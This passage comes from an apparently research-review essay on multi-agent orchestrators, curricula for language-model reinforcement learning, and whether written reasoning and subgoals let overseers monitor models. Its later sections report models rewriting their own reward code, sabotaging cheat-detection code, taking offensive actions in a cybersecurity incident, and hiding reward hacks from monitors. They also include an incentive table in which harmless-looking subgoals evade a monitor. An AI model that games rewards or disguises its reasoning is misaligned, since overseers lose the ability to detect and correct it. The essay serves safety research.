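DEPART comes closest to the feudal reward rule, because an executor can earn reward for doing its part well even when the task fails. But the executor's reward also depends on the team's result, which a strict feudal system would hide from it. Zhang warns that rewarding agents individually can lead them to focus on subtasks they can already solve.

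Context folding is another mixed case. One model opens a side branch for a subtask, and the branch's history is later reduced to a summary in the main transcript. HIPIF, described earlier, shortened completed subgoals in a similar way. As Zhang describes it, a branch earns roughly the main task's reward, plus or minus 0.2 depending on whether it stayed within its scope, so most of the reward is still shared. If the main task earns 0 for failure and 1 for success, a branch that stays within its scope would get about 0.2 in a failed task and 1.2 in a successful one. Agent A would earn 0.2 under this scheme, but so would C if it stuck to its assignment and found nothing.

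Assigning credit to the orchestrator is also difficult, because when it starts a sub-agent and the task succeeds, the transcript doesn't show whether the task would have succeeded without the sub-agent. Zhang argues that we can't determine this from ordinary training data unless it includes attempts from the same starting point both with and without the sub-agent.

E³-Orch, which came out a few months later, generates some of the missing comparisons. Training returns to a milestone or plan, samples a different decision and reruns the rest of the task. The reward for correctness is the estimated probability that a decision is better than one that failed every time in the same number of attempts. With four attempts, the reward is 0.5 for no successes, 0.92 for two and 0.996 for four. It therefore separates hopeless plans from workable ones much more clearly than workable plans from excellent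 ones. The reruns reduce the effect of luck in the workers' results, but they don't train the workers.

Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the orchestrator to decide when to stop, which would correspond to an option's termination rule. Puppeteer seems to be at least a partial exception, because its orchestrator can end the task by choosing a special terminating agent, and the penalty for computation encourages it to do so.

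### What each level sees

Kimi's sub-agents work in separate contexts, and only the relevant results go back to the orchestrator. In E³-Orch, a worker can use the output of earlier subtasks that its own depends on, and the orchestrator's history keeps one combined outcome for each milestone. Both arrangements resemble information hiding, but the reason for them is mainly practical. Dayan and Hinton hid details so that each level had fewer situations to learn about, whereas the Kimi developers want to keep the orchestrator's limited context from filling up.

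Hiding information has drawbacks that Dayan and Hinton recognised in 1992. A worker given the larger goal can sometimes find a shortcut around its manager's plan. The manager may also lack a detail that determines what will happen next. For example, a sub-agent that looks up a factory's capacity might find that the factory has closed. If its assignment mentions only capacity, it may not report the closure, and the orchestrator can't detect the omission.

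The table applies both rules to the main systems.

| System | Manager sets goals? | Who learns? | Worker rewarded for meeting its goal if the task fails? | Information hidden between levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakGAN | Yes, as vectors | Both levels | Yes | Partly |
| Ahilan and Dayan | Yes | Both levels | Yes | At least the task reward |
| Puppeteer | No | Orchestrator | No | No |
| E³-Orch | Yes | Orchestrator | No | Partly |
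| Uno-Orchestra | Yes | Orchestrator | No | Partly |
| Kimi's agent swarm | Yes | Orchestrator | No | Yes |
| Context folding | Yes | One model in both roles | Slightly | Mostly from the main transcript |

Only LeakGAN and the system by Ahilan and Dayan clearly follow the reward rule. GLIDER, the planner and controller described earlier, also follows it, but within a single language model. Puppeteer resembles a feudal hierarchy only in its chain of command. E³-Orch, Uno-Orchestra and Kimi's swarm have real managers that set tasks, but their workers are closer to tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also run several agents on one job, but as of May 2026 Zhang found no public account of whether the companies train this coordination with reinforcement learning, so they can't be classified.

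### When one agent does about as well

Orchestrators can improve results without being feudal. Liu and colleagues report that E³-Orch beat the strongest alternatives on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Cui and colleagues report that Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% across 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. Part of that saving comes from answering simple questions without splitting them up, which the orchestrator has learned to do.

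On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with the swarm. A single agent that discarded its accumulated history to free up context scored 74.9%. That is 14.3 points of the swarm's 17.8-point gain, so most of the swarm's advantage on this test may come from keeping contexts short. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, but there is no reported score for a single agent with context resets.

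The swarm's clearest advantage is speed. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent. The developers measure effort in critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 38, the total is 39. If the sub-agents split the same work evenly at 20 steps each, the total is 21. This measure rewards good division of labour but leaves out most of the computation, since a hundred sub-agents taking 20 steps each would also count as 21. Comparing the swarm with a single agent given the same total computation would be a fairer test of whether delegation improves the answers.

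Adding sub-agents doesn't guarantee a faster result. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Dividing the work well, with little waiting or repetition, mattered more than the number of agents.

Dang and colleagues compared Puppeteer with single-agent methods, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model throughout. The average score covers GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with very large numbers; MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects; a software task; and a writing task.

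| Method | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0% | 52.5% | 42.1% |
| Self-Refine (the model revises its answer) | 47.5% | 26.0% | 47.0% |
| AFlow (an optimised workflow) | 29.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Puppeteer before training | 24.7% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Puppeteer after training | 48.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |

A single-agent method matched the trained team on each of the two tests shown, but it was a different method each time, and none came close to the team's average. Training the orchestrator clearly helped here. With a mixed pool of small models, however, training raised the average only from 62.7% to 63.2% and lowered the scores on two of the four tests. Most of that team's ability came from its agents and was present before the orchestrator was trained.

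## Do curricula carry over to language models?

A curriculum changes only the training process, so developers can use one as easily with a flat model that writes single responses as with an agent that uses tools. How much the curriculum helps depends mainly on how often the model already succeeds.

### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that their outcomes differ is

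$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

At a success rate of 1%, increasing the group size from 8 attempts to 16 nearly doubles the chance of a useful group, but it also doubles the compute. A lone success among eight attempts gets a large advantage, so the model can learn from very hard problems, but it learns slowly. At a success rate of 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get one useful group.

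Training on other problems in the meantime can make a rare success even less likely. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played games in which a key usually worked but the evidence sometimes favoured switching to a hammer. When the models tried switching often enough, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. When they rarely tried it, training kept rewarding the key and cut the starting model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

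Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, studied the role of rare rewards in a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their agent, which is not a language model, picks a number and learns with REINFORCE to hit a target. If the reward rises smoothly as the agent gets closer, training time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and a curriculum barely helps. If the agent earns a noticeable reward only near the target, training time grows roughly as

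$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. Moving the start from four widths away to six makes training take about 9,000 times as long. When the researchers also charged the agent for effort, it could settle on doing almost nothing, which they call quitting. A curriculum could prevent both problems. A pretrained language model starts close to the target on many problems, so by this reasoning it should often need no curriculum.

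### Choosing problems by difficulty

The simplest way to handle useless groups is to discard them. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and several universities, samples 16 responses to each problem and discards the problem if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. It continues with new problems until the batch is full, a method called "dynamic sampling". With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, four other changes raised that to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.

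Dynamic sampling selects problems much as the learning-progress rule from older curricula does, but its effect is smaller than this similarity suggests. Groups with identical outcomes already contribute nothing to GRPO's update, so removing them doesn't change the update's average direction, apart from details of how the loss is averaged. Each update then includes more useful groups and is less noisy, which a larger batch would also achieve.

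*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that, on hard problems, dynamic sampling increases the penalty for wrong answers more than the credit for right ones. This is true per answer. With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, the average penalty for a wrong answer grows about 15-fold, because without dynamic sampling most wrong answers fall in all-wrong groups and get no penalty. The average credit for a right answer hardly changes. However, the advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so total credit and total penalty grow by the same factor, which makes the imbalance less worrying.

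The cost is a more serious concern. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) considers a version that keeps sampling one problem until it has both a success and a failure. On average this takes

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

attempts, which is 3 at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% and about 100 at 1%. Researchers usually report the number of updates, which can hide several times as much sampling. The DAPO team still reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling, and they point out that a few very long responses take up most of the generation time anyway. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) is less favourable, concluding that dynamic sampling adds cost without guaranteeing better performance.

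Adaptive curricula are meant to select useful problems before the model attempts them. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) periodically tested a model at each difficulty level of an arithmetic task. Their controller moves to harder problems sooner when the model is ahead of schedule, slows down when it falls behind, and widens the range of problems when accuracy on earlier levels drops. This beat both plain GRPO and fixed schedules, with the largest gains at intermediate difficulty, where outcomes within a group differ most often.

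*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports gains, especially on hard and unfamiliar tasks. Its schedule starts with some easy problems and then shifts quickly to harder ones, because training strictly from easy to hard can make the model forget earlier tasks or overfit to the easy ones. *CLPO* (2025) instead trains the model to rewrite its training problems at a more suitable difficulty.

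### When the order makes no difference

Most of these methods change both how much practice each problem gets and when the model sees it. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of order more carefully in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained models on artificial puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, gave every schedule the same number of updates, and tested the models on harder puzzles than any in training. In chain puzzles, each step uses the result of an earlier one, and training covered one to five steps. In part-whole puzzles, a single step combines many quantities, and training covered two to ten quantities.

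The table gives accuracy on the hardest test puzzles, after GRPO training in random or easy-to-hard order.

| Puzzle | Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 11 or more steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chain, 11 or more steps | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Chain, 11 or more steps | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Chain, 11 or more steps | Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
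| Part-whole, 16 or more quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Part-whole, 16 or more quantities | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |

Training helped a great deal in some cases, but the order of the examples didn't matter. Hard-to-easy and mixed schedules also did about as well as random sampling, and results were similar with supervised training and on a set of logic puzzles.

Before training, these models could already solve some problems at every level they trained on. The smaller Llama model solved 39% of five-step chain puzzles and 4% of part-whole puzzles with ten quantities. Even at 4%, 28% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures. The random order also kept supplying easier puzzles that exercised the same skill, so an easy-to-hard order could add little. The results may not hold for a training set made up only of problems the model almost never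 solves. The study also compares final accuracy, so a curriculum could still reach the same accuracy faster.

Other controlled comparisons found that order can matter. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that order can substantially change mathematical reasoning performance even when the data and training budget stay fixed, but whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order works better depends on the model and the task. In pretraining, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) got better results from ordered data than from the same data shuffled. Rare rewards can't explain that result, because pretraining provides feedback on every token. They also can't explain why Coconut needed a staged curriculum for latent reasoning, since it learned by imitation.

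### Starting near the end of a solution

If a model never solves a problem, changing when it trains on that problem won't help. But if a correct solution is available, the model can start partway through it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this idea, which comes from robotics, in a method called R3. The model first receives nearly the whole solution and must finish it. The starting point then moves back in stages until the model receives only the question. Like VinePPO, R3 restarts from saved prefixes, but it uses them to make the task easier rather than to estimate the value of a step.

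Suppose a solution has five stages, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes all five in only 0.24% of attempts, so 1.9% of groups of eight attempts are useful. If it starts at the last stage, it succeeds 30% of the time, so 94% of groups are useful. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that training raises the success rate at each stage to 90% before the starting point moves back.

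| Model starts at | Success rate | Useful groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 5 | 30% | 94% |
| Stage 4 | 27% | 92% |
| Stage 3 | 24% | 89% |
| Stage 2 | 22% | 86% |
| Stage 1 | 20% | 83% |
| Stage 1, without the curriculum | 0.24% | 1.9% |

By the time the model attempts the whole problem, it is 81 times more likely to solve it than at first. Although the reward still depends only on the final answer, the R3 paper compares the effect to supervising each step, because when the model starts near the end of a solution, a failure must come from one of the few remaining steps.

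Experiments have had mixed results. Havrilla and colleagues (2024) tried moving the start backwards, but their models still didn't discover solutions that the initial model couldn't reach. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), which describes that failure, adapts how much of the solution it reveals during training. Its models learned to complete problems that neither supervised training nor ordinary reinforcement learning could solve even partially. The adaptive schedule may explain the difference. With a fixed schedule, the start can move back before the model has learned the later stages, and the model then never achieves the success rates in the table.

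*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies a reverse curriculum to multi-turn agents, moving the starting point backwards along a recorded successful attempt. Later checkpoints succeeded from states farther and farther from the goal. But the agent practises only in states near the recorded route, and its own exploration may take it elsewhere. A household agent that always starts with the cup in its gripper gets little practice at finding a cup it has dropped. According to the paper, a reverse curriculum also leaves credit assignment within an attempt unsolved. Each late start requires restoring the environment, as repeated sampling for agents does.

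### Making the task longer

A developer without worked solutions can start with short tasks and lengthen them. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins easy maths problems into chains where later problems depend on earlier answers. The model trains on short chains first and longer ones later, and is rewarded only for the final result.

If the model solves each problem 70% of the time, it completes a chain of five in 17% of attempts and a chain of 20 in about 0.08%, or one in 1,250. If practice on shorter chains raises the rate for each problem to 95%, it completes a chain of 20 in 36% of attempts. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on gradually longer chains needs exponentially fewer samples than starting at full length.

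Training on chains of GSM8K school problems also raised accuracy on harder tests, including MATH-500 and AIME, by a factor of up to 2.06. This is better evidence than success on longer chains of the same kind would be, because competition problems aren't chains of school exercises. But a small improvement can produce a large ratio when the starting score is low.

For agents, length usually means the number of turns. ScalingInter-RL, the training method in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), begins with a small limit on turns and raises it on a schedule, so that the agent becomes competent at simple tasks before it explores for longer. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) argues that the limit should instead follow the agent's competence.

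A turn limit does not make a given task easier. An agent that needs ten turns to clean a cup and put it away can't succeed in five, so a low limit mainly selects tasks that are already short. It also favours acting quickly over looking around first, a habit the agent may have to unlearn when the limit rises. Starting the agent partway through a task avoids this problem because the remaining task is shorter.

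The theoretical case for curricula is strongest for long agent tasks, because success rates multiply over many turns, so the starting model is more likely to fail every attempt. The clearest negative results come from single-response tasks that the model could already solve some of the time.

### What else the tasks teach

Training on a task reinforces everything that tends to accompany success on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for the push that a behaviour gets from one batch of GRPO training:

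$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. A behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts gets ten times the push of one that appears in 1% with the same average advantage. Predictions that used both starting frequency and average advantage were more accurate than those that used starting frequency alone.

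Training can reinforce a behaviour that accompanies success without causing it. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait spread when it was correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait, it couldn't change. A curriculum can therefore help bad behaviour spread the same way it helps good behaviour, by making a rare step common enough to reinforce.

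In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. It could game the first by flattering a user's political views, and a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although no earlier task had trained it to do so. A model without the curriculum never did in 100,000 attempts. The rate was tiny and the tasks were artificial, so the study mainly showed that learning to game earlier tasks can lead a model to tamper with its own reward.

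In November 2025, MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers published a more realistic test, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also showed more unrelated misconduct in tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. This training had no progression from mild to serious misconduct, so the spread didn't depend on a curriculum. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

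A model could also learn reward-seeking, a habit more general than any particular cheat, in which it works out what the grader rewards and does that. *Physics of RL* explores when this habit would become dominant. In its mathematical model, the learner either reasons about the grader or relies on task-specific skills in each attempt. Both can eventually earn full reward, but what the learner finds out about graders may carry over to other tasks better than task-specific skills do. Each new task then reinforces reward-seeking further, so with more varied training it can start out rarer and still come to dominate. This requires reward-seeking to have an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as the task-specific skills. The author briefly tried training on increasingly difficult tasks in sequence instead of all at once, and the conclusions seemed to be the same.

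Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Mordig and colleagues suggest that developers should care more about the structural diversity of their training data than about its order, but this diversity may make reward-seeking more likely as well as improving reasoning.

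The direct evidence on reward-seeking is still thin. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and taught each that its grader favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so this result doesn't refute the finding for o3. Neither experiment varied the range of training tasks while holding everything else fixed.

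## Do readable subgoals make a model easier to oversee?

A model that has learned to game its grader may keep doing so after training, so developers need ways to notice. If an agent writes down its subgoals, developers can compare its actions with them. Suppose a household agent opens a drawer, looks in a cupboard and walks into another room. Each action could serve many purposes, but an observer who reads the subgoal "find a cup" knows what to expect for the next few turns and can notice when the agent starts doing something else. The observer also has less to read. In a 50-turn episode with ten subgoals, they can read the subgoals first and then inspect only the turns that don't fit.

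Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what it writes or from its activations. There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning can help. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during coding tasks for reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. This could be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model.

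### Why a written subgoal might be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons why written reasoning might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a limited number of sequential computations before it produces a token, so for a long chain of reasoning it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is propensity, a tendency to write out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. Necessity is the stronger reason, because a model that stopped writing would lose the ability to do the task. But neither reason guarantees that the text includes the part of the reasoning that would reveal misbehaviour.

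Some subgoals are also necessary because they can serve as the agent's memory of earlier turns, as in HiPER. An agent that wrote a misleading subgoal could then lose track of the task. But an agent that can see the whole transcript can work out its subgoal again at any time, so it doesn't need to write the subgoal down, and training could change whether it does.

Even an accurate subgoal gives the purpose of the next actions without the method. An agent with the subgoal "make the tests pass" could repair the program or tamper with the tests. The observer still has to check the actions, although the subgoal may show where to look.

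### Does the subgoal control the agent's actions?

HiPER writes the subgoal before the action, so the action can depend on the subgoal. It may not, because the same network also receives the latest observation and could choose an action from that alone. In runs by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, one HiPER agent still did well after it had almost stopped following the subgoal format, which gives some reason to doubt that its actions depended on the subgoals.

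A direct test would replace the subgoal and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the task is to put a clean cup and a clean plate in a cabinet.

1. Pause the agent just after it has written "find a cup".
2. Change the text to "find a plate", keeping the same task, observations and history.
3. Continue many times from both versions, and count how often the agent goes for each object.
4. Repeat with a paraphrase such as "look for a cup", and with irrelevant text of the same length.

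If the subgoal controls the actions, replacing it should redirect the agent, but paraphrasing it should not. Both subgoals need to serve the task, since an agent that ignores "find a candle" may just be following its original instructions. The last step needs its controls because removing a plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of every later token. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares an agent's activations with and without a plan in its history, notes this problem and recommends filler of equal length, shuffled plans and paraphrases to isolate the effect of the plan's content.

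A cheaper check needs no new actions in the environment. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measure how much a piece of reasoning helps to predict the output that follows it. Adapted to subgoals, and leaving out their adjustment for length, the score for action $a_i$ after subgoal $g_i$ would be

$$\log \pi(a_i \mid s, g_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s, g_k)\right)$$

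where $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are subgoals that the agent might write in the same situation $s$. If there are two subgoals, and the action has a probability of 0.9 after its own subgoal and 0.1 after the other, the score is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the score is 0 and the subgoal made no difference. The check should cover several turns, because looking for a cup and looking for a plate may both start with walking to the kitchen.

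None of the HiPER and STAC experiments described earlier replaced a subgoal in this way, and nobody seems to have published such a test on a language agent trained to write subgoals. Researchers have run or proposed similar tests on other kinds of text, such as the sentence replacements by Bogdan and colleagues. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one of an agent's reasoning steps with a contradictory one and reruns everything after it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric, into a decision. Every edit to the structure has a known correct consequence, so researchers can tell whether the model followed the edit.

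The largest related experiment tested human-written plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. The researchers removed the plan, cut or added stages, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps. Compliance varied a lot between models. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left out stages or did them in the wrong order. Repeating the plan reduced these violations and helped the agents fix more bugs.

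Removing a stage from the plan lowered performance even when the agent usually skipped that stage. A plan can therefore affect an agent's behaviour without describing it, so an overseer needs evidence that the behaviour changes in the way the plan describes. The agents in this study received their plans as instructions, and they may treat plans they write themselves differently. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents' own plans may be plausible justifications after the fact.

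Anthropic ran a related check after a cybersecurity incident. Its model Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real situation clearer, the model's written assessment changed much more than its behaviour. It acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions.

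### Text written after the decision

A replacement test can also fail because the model had already reached its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a solution, they used the model's activations to estimate whether it already gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps. On ProsQA, which the researchers chose as a test of planning, agreement averaged about 27%.

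In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing but the model was still writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text at these steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, so much of that text wasn't contributing to the result.

The 58% figure covers only mismatches, and the categories overlap, so it doesn't mean that 58% of the reasoning was for show. The measure is also strict. A model that has a good guess and checks it before stating it would count as mismatched, even though checking isn't misleading. But the study shows that an observer can't assume a decision happened at the point where it seems to happen in the text. For subgoals, the best places to run a replacement test are turns where the agent could still reasonably do several things.

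### What training does to the text

HiPER trains its subgoals on the task reward alone. This avoids rewarding the agent for subgoals that merely look good to an observer, but it also leaves accuracy unrewarded. Inaccurate subgoals may cause little trouble in a simulated kitchen, where the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, but they matter more when the reward is flawed.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with three models and three deliberately flawed rewards. The models earned reward for exceeding a word limit they had been told to respect, for preferring Gemini's answers over equally good ones from Claude, or for writing programs that passed only some of the tests. Yan and Hewitt also trained control models on the correct rewards. By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked 87% of the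 time, compared with 5% for the controls.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the hacks. On the length task, a model could write three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. A second language model, acting as the monitor, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. One of the study's measures multiplies the share of attempts correctly flagged by the share correctly left alone. The monitor averaged 0.17 on it, while flipping a coin would score 0.25. These hacks needed little planning, so the models had no need to write about them, and results on the coding task varied widely between runs. Still, the monitor missed most of the hacks even though nobody had penalised the reasoning. An agent with a subgoal field could fail in the same way, by writing the subgoal its instructions suggest while acting to get the reward.

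As a partial remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model study a sample of attempts and their rewards and guess what the reward favoured. They put its guess in the prompt during training, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method makes hacking easier to see but isn't meant to prevent it.

Penalties can make the text even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that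 usually accompany hacking became 26% more common.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. But penalising suspicious subgoals would apply the same kind of pressure to a much shorter text, which the model could probably clean up more easily without changing its behaviour.

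Even a penalty on a model's final output can make its reasoning less informative. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalizing a model for admitting in its output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. The same network produces both, so training that changes one can also change the other.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentive behind such results. The agent is rewarded for finishing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 2, and the monitor reads the agent's subgoals.

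| What the agent does | Chance of success | Chance of getting caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Breaks it and writes a revealing subgoal | 90% | 60% | −0.3 |
| Breaks it and writes a harmless-looking subgoal | 90% | 20% | 0.5 |

Training on this reward favours the agent in the third row. If a monitor caught this agent more than 25% of the time, following the rule would be the best choice. Baum objects that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, so each improvement may be temporary. This argument is theoretical, and how fast an agent would find the third strategy depends on how often it tries it.

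### Can developers train a model to be easier to monitor?

Anwar and colleagues suggest rewarding informative reasoning without a monitor. Their method rewards a piece of reasoning more when it makes the following output more predictable than other reasoning for the same prompt would. A second term limits how much the model can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without this term, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code of phrases that predict its output perfectly but mean nothing to people.

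They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor.

| Training | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model that hides cheating) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

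With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing but exposes it, from replacement, in which it changes what it does. Their objective doesn't favor either one.

Training could apply the same idea to subgoals by rewarding those that help predict the next several actions. This reward would also give the agent a reason to keep its subgoals informative even when it doesn't need them as memory. However, a subgoal can predict actions well without explaining their purpose.

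### Messages between agents

An orchestrator's message to a sub-agent is more likely to control behaviour than a note an agent writes to itself. A sub-agent with a separate context gets information about its task only from its tools and the message, so the orchestrator has to include what the sub-agent needs. Most of the orchestrators described earlier also work with frozen sub-agents. Since those sub-agents learned from ordinary text, orchestrators do best when they use language the sub-agents already understand, which people can usually understand too.

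Training both sides together removes that restraint, and they could settle on a shorthand that works only for them. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern about a single model's reasoning, since earlier research found that language models trained only on outcomes can drift away from legible English. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether messages between jointly trained agents become harder to read. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines the related question of whether the kind of planning an agent declares survives the handoff from planner to executor. Most benchmarks report only whether the agent succeeded, so a broken handoff can go unnoticed.

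Clear messages may still leave out much of the task. Each sub-agent's assignment covers one part, and only the orchestrator has the whole plan. An observer who reads one message has the same limited view as the sub-agent that receives it, so monitoring a team requires the full record of requests between agents.

### When the higher level is latent

If a model makes its high-level decisions in its activations, overseers may have no subgoals to read. Korbak and colleagues warn that models with latent reasoning might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The argument from necessity, which holds that a model has to write out long computations, would then fail.

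The first direct comparison is less discouraging than this suggests. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written reasoning, two kinds of latent reasoning and no reasoning, using Llama models with 1 billion parameters on school maths and commonsense questions. The researchers added the correct answer to a prompt as a hint, phrased as the user's guess, and counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from the hinted attempt alone.

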